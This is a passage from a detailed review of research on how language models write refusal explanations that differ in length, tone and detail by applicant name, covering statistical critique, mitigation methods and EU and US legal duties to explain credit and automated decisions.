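The race result rules out a large average difference in length but not a modest one. Veldanda gives no margin of error, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. The absolute gap in words has a mean of 29.9 and a Cohen's d of 0.457, so its standard deviation is 29.9/0.457, or about 65 words. The standard deviation of the signed gap is then about √(29.9² + 65²), or 72 words. If this holds for the race pairs too, the margin of error over 145 pairs is about 12 words in either direction. The true average could then range from 14 fewer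 words for minority applicants to 10 more.

### Four significant results out of 25

Four of the table's 25 signed gaps are significant at the 5% level. If group made no difference, we would expect about one by chance. If the 25 results were also independent, the probability of four or more would be about 3%, so finding four would be fairly good evidence that at least one gap is real.

However, the results are not independent, because several come from the same texts. Longer explanations usually contain more sentences, and the program counts reasons by grouping sentences, so the extra words and extra reasons in women's explanations are nearly the same finding.

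The two results for religion may also have a single cause. If the program found fewer sentences in the explanations for Muslim applicants, for instance because the model used bulleted lists less often, it would tend to count fewer reasons and give a higher reading grade, even if the content was the same.

Veldanda did not correct these tests for the number of comparisons. Only four of the 25 p-values are below 0.05, so the Benjamini-Hochberg correction that the paper uses elsewhere would require a p-value of 0.008 or less. The religion result for reasons (p = 0.032) would not meet that threshold. The gender result for length very likely wouldn't either, because 63 of 105 pairs gives a p-value of about 0.05, or slightly less after leaving out pairs of equal length.

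The small number of templates is also a problem, especially for religion. The 40 religion pairs come from only eight templates, so if the five models always reacted alike, there would be only eight independent results. Only a unanimous result would then be significant, since seven of eight in the same direction would give p = 0.07. Muslim applicants received fewer reasons in 62% of pairs, which would correspond to five of the eight templates (p = 0.73).

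The gender result is based on more templates (21), but 60% of them is about 13, which gives p = 0.38 if the models always agree. The models surely disagree sometimes, so the correct p-values are lower than these, but probably higher than the paper's.

A handful of extreme pairs could also explain the size of these gaps. The average of 17.3 extra words for women adds up to about 1,800 words over 105 pairs. Five pairs in which the man got a one-line dismissal and the woman got a full explanation would produce that total. For Muslim applicants, two pairs with a similarly large difference would more than account for the average shortfall of 14.2 words.

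Qwen3 wrote the one-line dismissals, so the token limit may also have influenced these averages. The limit would not fully explain the sign tests, which count how many pairs differ in each direction and ignore the size of the difference. Reporting the signed gaps separately for each model would show whether the other four also gave women longer explanations.

### The ranking of axes and the intersectional result

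Veldanda also orders the five axes by Cohen's d, averaged over the eight metrics. Religion ranks highest (0.82), followed by intersectional identities (0.72), race (0.71), age (0.68) and gender (0.65). These values come from absolute gaps, so they do not show which group a model treats worst.

The paper's account of religion is also inconsistent. It reports that religion is not the worst axis on any of the eight metrics, yet the only two values of d above 1 are for religion, at 1.07 for the number of reasons and 1.19 for lexical complexity. Religion must therefore have the highest d on those two metrics. The paper may have used average gaps instead of d to identify the worst axis, but it does not say so. Veldanda warns that the religion results are preliminary because the sample is small.

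Veldanda found no sign that the gaps were larger for people in two disadvantaged groups than for people in one. All eight corrected p-values were above 0.8, and on six metrics the average gap was within 5% of the average for single attributes. But this comparison had only 35 pairs from seven templates. It also used absolute gaps, so it cannot show whether Black women, for example, get worse explanations than Black men or White women.

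### Later measurements

Young and Matthews also found that models differed much more than patient groups did, although they measured decisions. The share of responses that gave the White male reference patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. They caution that the hosting company, software and prompt format also differed between models. The same caution applies to Veldanda's ranking, because three of the models ran on Groq and the other two on their developers' own services.

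Van den Bulck and colleagues produced their explanations on 29 and 30 October 2026, several months after Veldanda's paper. They also tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To measure tone, they counted positive and negative words from a standard list:

net sentiment = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

Six differences in tone remained significant after correction, two of them for GPT-4.1. When it explained why students had to take remedial classes, the tone scores of its explanations were 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered their score from 0.44 to 0.36. That drop of 0.08 is smaller than the effect of replacing one positive word with a negative one in a text with 20 positive or negative words. Few readers would notice it, but it is good evidence that the group label affects tone, because nothing else in the record changed.

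Two other models changed their tone in response to labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote more negatively about credit applicants aged 30 or over when the prompt gave their age as 25 (the score fell from 0.04 to −0.03). Mistral Large wrote more negatively about students under 17 when the prompt disclosed their protected attributes, including age (0.29, compared with 0.42 without them). By contrast, Ministral 14B, a smaller Mistral model, wrote more negatively about women's credit records even when the prompt labelled the women as men (0.03, compared with 0.12 for actual men). Something in the records must have caused that difference, but Van den Bulck and colleagues could explain only part of it.

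A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. GPT-4.1 had the smallest gaps in Veldanda's ranking, but the student's sex clearly affected its tone. Claude showed no significant difference in tone, but it accounted for 17 of the 34 significant differences in which facts the explanations mentioned, mostly because of its disclaimers about race and gender.

Van den Bulck and colleagues did not measure length, hedging or reading difficulty, and they tested models no newer than Veldanda's. There do not appear to be comparable measurements for newer models, so Veldanda's figures, which come from five models, may not hold for later ones.

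Groq, the service that Veldanda used, is already withdrawing two of the five models. It shut down Qwen3 32B for free and developer accounts on 17 July 2026 and set 16 August as the shutdown date for Llama 3.3 70B, recommending GPT-OSS 120B as the replacement for both (Groq, 2026). Customers who followed that advice for Llama moved from a model with some of the smallest gaps in the ranking to the one with the second-largest.

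## Attempts to narrow the gaps

Organisations that use a language model usually can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. Veldanda tried two instructions on Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the models with the largest gaps. The first was to ignore all personal characteristics and reason only from objective facts. The second was to write equally detailed and respectful explanations whatever the person's background.

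The two instructions significantly reduced the original gaps in only six of 32 comparisons, which covered eight metrics and two models. Both instructions reduced the gap in how much an explanation changes with the decision, for both models. They also reduced the gap in the number of reasons in GPT-OSS's explanations, from an average of 4.2 reasons to 3.2 with one instruction and 3.1 with the other. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in word count, sentiment, hedging, reading grade, type-token ratio or domain terms.

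Qwen3's average gap in length rose from 74.0 to 101.1 words when the prompt told it to ignore personal characteristics. Veldanda describes the increase as not significant, but the paper tested only for reductions, so its test could not have detected an increase. Six more pairs, each containing a one-line dismissal and a full-length explanation, would account for the whole rise.

The test could also have missed useful improvements. It compared 80 gaps measured with an instruction against 80 measured without one, as if they came from unrelated scenarios. If the signed gaps followed a bell curve, an instruction would have had to shrink them by nearly 40% for the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Comparing each template's gaps with and without the instruction would probably have been more sensitive.

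### The metric that improved

The measure of how much an explanation changes with the decision is called the Explanation Faithfulness Proxy (EFP). The model justifies the stated decision, such as a refusal, and then justifies the opposite decision in the same scenario. A program turns each text into an embedding and compares the two:

EFP = 1 − cosine similarity

Suppose the refusal and approval texts have a similarity of 0.60 for Emily and 0.90 for Lakisha. Emily's EFP is 0.40 and Lakisha's is 0.10, so the gap is 0.30. Lakisha's refusal text is very similar to her approval text, which suggests that it contains little about why the lender refused her.

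Both instructions greatly reduced the average EFP gap, by 78% to 95%:

| Model | No instruction | Ignore personal characteristics | Equal detail and respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.344 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.128 | 0.028 | 0.023 |

A smaller gap may not be an improvement. In the example, the gap would disappear if Lakisha's explanation became as specific as Emily's, but also if Emily's became as generic as Lakisha's. Veldanda acknowledges that the EFP gap cannot distinguish these cases. Reporting the average EFP as well would help, because it would rise from 0.25 to 0.40 in the first case and fall to 0.10 in the second.

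It is also unclear which texts the comparison used. Veldanda reports collecting 320 explanations with the instructions, one for each combination of template, model and instruction. But measuring a gap requires two explanations, and measuring an EFP gap requires four. The figure may refer to prompt pairs. If it doesn't, some of the texts must have come from the original run, and part of the fall could be due to mixing the two sets.

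### Why instructions may fail

If most of the gaps are ordinary variation, the instructions had little unequal treatment to remove. The model also processes only one applicant at a time, so when the prompt asks for equal detail, it has no other explanation to compare against.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that similar instructions can backfire when models make decisions. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had versions that varied the person's race and gender, and one that mentioned neither. The table shows the average difference, in logits, between the answers with and without race and gender. A shift of one logit multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

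| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, but the average differences between groups mostly shrank. Absolute distances don't capture this partial benefit. Veldanda tested the instructions only on absolute gaps and could have missed a similar benefit.

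An instruction that works in a short test may fail in a real system. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple anti-bias prompts stopped working when hiring prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups.

### Do the gaps come from pre-training?

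Veldanda hypothesises that models acquire the style gaps in pre-training, when they learn to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Post-training, or alignment, in which developers teach models to follow instructions and behave as they want, would then reinforce the gaps. This would explain why the instructions failed, but the failure is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because gaps from post-training, ordinary variation or the token limit could persist despite an instruction just as easily.

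In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied which habits persist when the prompt changes. They asked models to choose things at random, then checked whether the models still favoured the same answer when the question came up in everyday scenarios. One version of the open model Olmo 3 7B nearly always chose the monarch butterfly, however they asked. It also favoured the number 42, but mostly stopped choosing it when they reworded the question.

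Olmo's developers publish the model at each stage of training, so the researchers could trace when these habits appeared. Favourites that survived rewording affected 9.8% of the 4,442 questions after pre-training and 12.6% at the end of training, while those that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. A prompt encouraging variety removed about 15% of the lasting favourites and 23% of the wording-dependent ones, so it was slightly less effective against habits from pre-training. But about two-thirds of the favourites that remained were wording-dependent, and these mostly arise later in training, so whether a habit survives the prompt is a poor guide to when it began.

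Comparing a pre-trained model with its post-trained version is a better test. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) made this comparison for hiring decisions in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They tested 29 models, including ten matched pairs, on résumés that stated the candidates' gender, race and disability status. The pre-trained models showed only small demographic effects. Post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large.

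However, the pre-trained models also gave little weight to qualifications, and a model that chooses almost at random will show little bias of any kind. Post-training increased the weight on qualifications by a factor of 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to that weight, the gender and race effects grew by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5, and the disability effect shrank.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used names and graduation dates as signals, which are closer to Veldanda's. Across ten models, the post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely than the pre-trained ones to call back older applicants. In Olmo, the age bias came from supervised fine-tuning.

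*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found evidence in the other direction. Models with the same pre-training had more similar cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) than models with the same instruction data.

Only one of these comparisons measured style. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) tested three small open models on work-related questions, adding statements such as "For reference, I'm a woman". Post-training introduced a gap in reading level between answers to high-income and low-income users, and widened the gaps by age and education. Gaps by race and gender were small both before and after post-training. However, the prompts described the user, and the answers stopped at 100 tokens.

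Post-training can create or enlarge demographic effects, so Veldanda's hypothesis needs a direct test on decision explanations. Llama 3.3 70B, one of Veldanda's five models, would suit this test because its pre-trained version is public. Researchers could give the pre-trained and post-trained versions the same templates and compare the signed gaps, adding a few worked examples to help the pre-trained version write explanations.

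### Removing the demographic signal

An organisation can remove the name before the model sees the file and have a program add it to the finished letter. Two prompts that differ only in the name then become identical, so only variation between runs can make the explanations differ. This works whether the model would have reacted to race, class or an unfamiliar spelling.

However, the removal has to cover every demographic signal. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for outcomes such as a promotion or a mortgage. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the files contained both a gender field and a gendered name. Deleting the field but keeping the names lowered this only to 54.1%. Real files also contain other signals, such as pronouns, schools and the applicant's own writing. Some signals have to stay, such as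 a patient's age in triage.

Asking a model to forget what it has read does not work as well as removing the information. Christian and Mazor showed models a scenario, then a version without race and gender, and told them to imagine they had seen only the second. This instruction moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave when they saw only the redacted version. Having a fresh copy of the model answer the redacted version and showing that answer to the first model did work, and the first model usually adopted it. But when the models did the redacting themselves, they often left in gendered pronouns. Even with the two instructions that prompted the most redaction, these pronouns remained in 18% to 33% of GPT-4.1's requests to the copy and 65% to 78% of Qwen's.

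Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, developed a more selective method with three stages:

1. A program finds phrases that state the user's identity, and a language model judges whether each phrase affects the information needed for the answer.
2. A model rewrites the question without the irrelevant phrases and answers the rewritten version.
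3. As an option, a model adapts the style of the answer to the user. If a check finds that the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral answer instead.

For example, if a high school student asks about a religious custom for Jewish males, the method removes the reference to the student but keeps "Jewish males".

The researchers tested three models with 18 stated identities. They measured how far each identity's score was from the average over all identities. The table shows how much this spread changed compared with ordinary prompting.

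| Test | Instruction to disregard identity | Identity-robust generation |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | −11% | −77% |
| Difficult general knowledge | −73% | −89% |
| Ambiguous questions | −10% | −73% |
| Refusing harmful requests | +32% | −57% |

One model, GPT-OSS 20B, accounts for most of the improvement in general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 77%, but it is 69% if each combination of model and test counts equally. The method did not lower quality. Llama 3.3 70B answered 80.5% of the factual questions correctly with it and 80.3% when the prompt mentioned no identity. People who checked 500 rewritten questions agreed with 98.8% of them. One rewrite wrongly removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

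These tests measured the quality of answers to users who stated their identity, not the style of explanations about people with different names. The third stage could still help with decision explanations. In one test, its answers to a high school student and to someone with a PhD had clearly different reading levels but differed little in accuracy. An organisation that offers plain and detailed versions of an explanation could use this stage to help keep the reasons the same in both.

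Removing names does not ensure good explanations, because a model may still dismiss some applicants in one line, even though names no longer affect which applicants it treats this way.

### Fixed formats and reason codes

A fixed format can prevent one-line dismissals. An organisation could require every refusal to contain two reasons, the evidence for each and one suggestion, and use a program to reject any text that lacks one of these parts. A length limit would also keep word counts similar, as it did in the career advice experiment, though the amount of hedging there could still vary.

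A model can still fit the format without adding substance. It may rephrase the first reason to fill the space for the second, or invent a second reason if the decision had only one. A format also does not control the judgement behind the text. In Priest's study of bank complaints, two of the systems had to answer in a fixed format with a reason of at most 50 words, but their decisions still varied with the wording.

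Reason codes leave the model even less freedom. Each code stands for a fixed phrase, such as "repayment period too long". If the system that made the decision selects the code and a program prints the phrase, everyone with the same code reads the same words, so the tone, hedging and reading level cannot depend on the applicant's name.

If a language model selects the code, the gap may move from the wording to the reason. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, GPT-4o mini described the most important factor correctly less often for women than for men. Codes can also be too vague to help. An applicant who reads "Repayment period too long" does not learn what period the bank usually approves. A program could insert that figure from the bank's records, making the letter more useful without giving the model more to write.

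### Rewriting everything in one style

Priest tested whether a standard style would remove the small differences in remedies that the main audit had linked to how people write. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 36 versions of each of 500 complaints in plain, neutral and polite prose, with the events in order. GPT-4o-mini and Jev then chose remedies on a scale from 0 (no action) to 2 (compensation). The table shows the average remedy for the first style minus the average for the second.

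| System | Styles compared | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | College and high school | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini | High and low social status | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Jev | Older and younger | 0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev | College and high school | 0.008 | −0.007 |

GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps fell by 94% and 87%, but two of Jev's gaps reversed direction and were almost as large as before. An organisation would therefore have to test the rewriting step together with the system that makes its decisions. A smaller repeat with 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm GPT-4o-mini's reductions.

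Rewriting did not make individual decisions detectably more consistent, perhaps because each rewrite introduces its own new wording. At least one of two AI checkers flagged a material change of fact in 6.5% of the rewritten texts. The rewrites were also less emotional, which could hide signs that a customer is in distress.

This method would do little for Veldanda's prompt pairs, whose wording already matches. An organisation could instead rewrite the finished explanations in one house style. That might make the tone and reading level more consistent, but it could not restore a reason the original left out.

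### Changing the model

People with access to a model's internal activity can also alter it directly. Karvonen and Marks identified patterns in this activity associated with race and gender and neutralised them while the model was running. This reduced bias in hiring decisions in every scenario they tested. Customers of closed models such as GPT-4.1 cannot do this themselves.

A similar method might affect style. Fuentes and Mueller found that race and gender changed the models' internal representation of a user's expertise but barely changed reading level. When the researchers strengthened that representation directly, the models wrote more difficult text.

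Veldanda recommends training models on balanced pairs of explanations but did not test this. Developers could, for instance, train a model to give the same explanation for both names in a pair. This should help whether the gaps come from the group or from ordinary variation, because it discourages any reaction to the name. It might not require much data. When Vo and colleagues trained Olmo on varied answers to 60 questions, the share of all 4,442 questions with a favourite answer fell from 35.8% to 21.0%. However, they aimed to make short answers more varied, and making long explanations more consistent may be harder.

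## Effects on readers and legal duties to explain

Whether the gaps are worth narrowing depends partly on how they affect readers. Veldanda measured only the texts and listed the lack of human ratings as a limitation. Other researchers have tested how people respond to different explanations, but mostly compared more pronounced differences than the typical gaps here, which are a median of 13.5 words and an average of about one hedge per 100 words.

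### Length, hedging and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants read a model's answer with an explanation, which came in three lengths and three levels of certainty. The researchers measured how confident participants were in the answer. Longer explanations made participants more confident, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

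The model's wording of its certainty also strongly affected people's confidence. They were least confident after reading "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the model sounded sure. This held in all three versions of the experiment, with Bayes factors above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times more probable if the wording mattered than if it didn't.

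HDS would not detect this difference. Neither "I am not sure" nor "I am somewhat sure" contains a phrase on Veldanda's list, so both score 0. The experiment also doesn't show how one extra "may" per 100 words would affect readers, since a single "may" is a much weaker signal than an explicit statement that the answer is uncertain.

These results complicate Veldanda's view that a shorter explanation is a disadvantage. Women were better off if the extra words in their explanations gave another reason, but they might be less likely to challenge a mistake if those words only made the refusal more convincing. Hedging could encourage challenges, because an applicant who reads that her income "may" be too low might be more inclined to ask the bank to check. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on models that sound overconfident,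 so a letter without hedges isn't necessarily better.

Applicants know their own finances and have more at stake than the participants in such experiments, so they may spot an error that an outsider would miss. The results probably apply better to a loan officer or a nurse who reads a model's explanation of someone else's case.

### Readers see only one letter

In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people tended to trust a model's answers whatever type of explanation came with them. When they could compare several answers, they trusted those with an explanation more, especially if the model wrote the explanation after answering. In these comparisons, false explanations lowered trust.

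A rejected applicant usually sees only their own letter. An applicant named Lakisha can't know that she might have received a fuller explanation if her name were Emily. An organisation could therefore send unequal explanations for years without getting a complaint about the difference.

Even a whole explanation may change trust only slightly. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that suggests which settings to try next. Visual, rule-based and written explanations all raised trust significantly compared with no explanation. In the group with written explanations, the average total on a trust questionnaire rose from 59.3 to 60.9, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Making an explanation 13 or 14 words longer would therefore probably have an even smaller effect.

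A rejected applicant needs a reason more than she needs to trust the bank, and a one-line dismissal doesn't give her one. A more useful experiment would show each participant one explanation from a real prompt pair, then ask what they would change before reapplying and whether they would appeal.

The size of that experiment would depend on which gaps it tested. Researchers would need about 63 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 1,570 per version for a tenth of a standard deviation. A small study could therefore show whether one-line dismissals hurt applicants, but testing the typical gaps would require a large one.

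### Perceived fairness and appeals

People judge a process partly by its result. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), researchers randomly told participants that an algorithm had passed or failed them. Those who failed rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed. Both people in a prompt pair get the same result, so any effect of style would be in addition to this one, and 13 words would probably have a smaller effect than failing.

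There is less research on what people do after they feel unfairly treated. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2021 review, found only a few studies of the consequences. Their early results suggest that perceived unfairness harms an organisation's reputation and makes people more willing to leave the organisation.

A letter's instructions for appealing may matter more than its tone. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites research showing that people consider a process fairer when they have a legitimate way to contest the decision, and prefer a new decision-maker to hear the appeal. It also describes social media users who wanted to challenge the removal of their posts but got no clear instructions, no reply or no access to a human. Veldanda's style metrics don't measure whether a letter explains how to appeal. An auditor could easily add this as a yes-or-no question and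 compare the answers across groups.

None of these experiments gave readers refusals that differed in detail or tone by demographic group. The results suggest that large differences in length and certainty can affect readers, but they do not show how much the typical gaps between groups affect them.

### What the law requires

A refusal letter raises three legal questions: whether the organisation gave an explanation at all, whether the explanation was specific enough, and whether giving one group worse explanations of the same decision could itself be discrimination. The main rules in the EU and the United States address the first two.

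| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of the AI system | Organisation that uses it | How to interpret and use the system's output |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation that uses the system | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation responsible for the data | Person subject to an automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied |
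| US Regulation B | Lender | Refused credit applicant | The principal reasons |

Article 13 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions and to make the systems transparent enough for "deployers", the organisations that use them, to interpret the output. Veldanda relies on Article 13 and describes it as requiring explanations that let people understand and contest decisions, but the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, does not give affected people this right. A bank does not breach Article 13 by sending a customer a poor refusal letter.

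Article 13 could still matter indirectly, because it requires the instructions to describe, "when appropriate", how the system performs for specific groups of people. A provider that knew its system often wrote one-line dismissals for Muslim applicants might have to tell the bank. It is unclear from the text whether the style of an explanation counts as performance.

Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of an AI system, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage.

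That last condition could exclude cases like those in Veldanda's experiment, where the model only writes the justification. If a bank employee refuses a loan without help from a high-risk system and uses a language model only to write the letter, Article 86 may not apply.

Where the article applies, a letter must state the system's role in the decision, however long or courteous it is. A short one that gives that role and the main reasons might be enough.

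### Which parts of the AI Act apply now

Veldanda's May 2026 paper gave August 2026 as the expected date of full enforcement. In July, the EU postponed much of it because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by EU product laws (Annex I).

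The postponement does not cover the chapter containing Article 86. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments leave other dates unchanged. Formally, people therefore already have the right to an explanation.

The right may have little effect yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed the article too.

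The amended Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after it. Read literally, this would also exempt an unchanged hiring system from Article 86. Replacing the system's language model might count as a significant change, and companies replace models often. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

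### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means in a February 2025 case, summarised in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the full judgment, available from the legal database BAILII, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

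The court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the firm used and how, so that she can contest the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. If a firm considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must show that part to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

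The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. In an invented example, a bank could write, "We would have approved this loan with a repayment period of 24 months instead of 48." This sentence has 16 words and no jargon or hedges. It would score low on Veldanda's metrics for length and domain terms, but it tells the applicant exactly what to change.

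The words "actually applied" are also a problem when a language model justifies someone else's decision, because the model has no access to the real reasons unless the organisation provides them. Without those reasons, two applicants could get equally long, warm and readable explanations that both fail the court's test.

The judgment requires the information to be concise and in plain language, which makes style part of the duty to explain. The standard applies to each person separately, so an unintelligible letter is inadequate even if everyone gets the same one, and two adequate letters can differ in length or tone.

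The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but that category is broader than it sounds. The court had already held in 2023 that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A bank can't necessarily avoid the duty by having an employee approve what the system recommends.

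### Specific reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to send an adverse-action notice when they refuse credit. The lender has 30 days to send the notice and can either state the specific reasons or tell applicants that they have a right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

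Any reasons the lender gives must be specific. Under the rule, quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, it is not enough to cite the lender's internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying credit score.

This rule separates good explanations from bad ones better than some of the style metrics do. "The applicant's creditworthiness does not satisfy our underwriting standards" scores high on domain-term density but cites only internal standards, so it would probably fail the rule. The curt refusal in Veldanda's opening example would probably fail too if it concerned a loan, but it concerns a job, and Regulation B covers only credit. Both explanations in the earlier loan example name obstacles in the applicant's file, so their differences in hedging and reading difficulty might not matter legally.

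A lender can deny credit without sending a formal letter. In an official comment on the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives the example of a lender that tells a customer it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. This counts as a denial, and the notice rules apply, because the lender has evaluated the customer's information and communicated its decision. A bank's chatbot could presumably trigger the same duty by telling a customer that the bank would turn them down.

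The CFPB, which writes Regulation B, has withdrawn some guidance on these notices. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists a 2022 circular about credit decisions based on complex algorithms, withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) also lists a 2023 circular about using the bureau's sample forms. Withdrawing a circular doesn't change the regulation, so lenders that use language models still have to give specific reasons.

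### Could unequal style be discrimination?

A bank might give a specific reason in every letter but consistently send colder, vaguer letters to applicants with distinctively Black names. It is unsettled whether that difference alone could be unlawful discrimination.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, which could include the refusal letter. American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of their group, and disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than another without adequate justification.

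Disparate impact has become harder to rely on. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, a rule issued in April 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports a lawsuit seeking to overturn it, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation. Disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, so a mortgage letter could still raise the issue.

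The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate rather than statements that merely create a negative impression. A cold letter might discourage an applicant from applying again, but it would rarely state such an intent.

Disparate treatment remains unlawful, but it may be difficult to prove. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A letter written by a language model is unlikely to contain such evidence. An applicant's lawyer could rerun the system with a name associated with a different race and compare the two letters, but the bank could answer that another name associated with the same race would have changed the letter just as much.

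A claimant alleging disparate impact would need a signed gap showing that one group does worse on average. A claimant alleging disparate treatment would need to show that the model reacted to her group and not just to her particular name. Veldanda's absolute gaps don't establish either. Either claimant would also have to persuade a court that the difference harmed her, which seems much easier if her explanation left out a reason than if it was 13 words shorter.

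EU law is similarly open to argument. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a characteristic such as ethnic origin. A prompt pair creates this comparison, but a court would have to decide whether a vaguer explanation of the same refusal is less favourable treatment. The right in Article 86 does not settle this, because it concerns the explanation each person receives and doesn't mention equality between explanations.

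This uncertainty also affects who may gather the evidence. An auditor can test prompt pairs with invented applicants, but comparing the letters that real applicants received may require data on their ethnic origin or religion, which EU law protects especially strictly. The July regulation lets more organisations use such data to detect bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. For organisations that use AI systems, the permission covers only biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The regulation does not oblige a bank to check its real letters, and the bank's right to do so could depend on whether unequal explanations count as such a bias.
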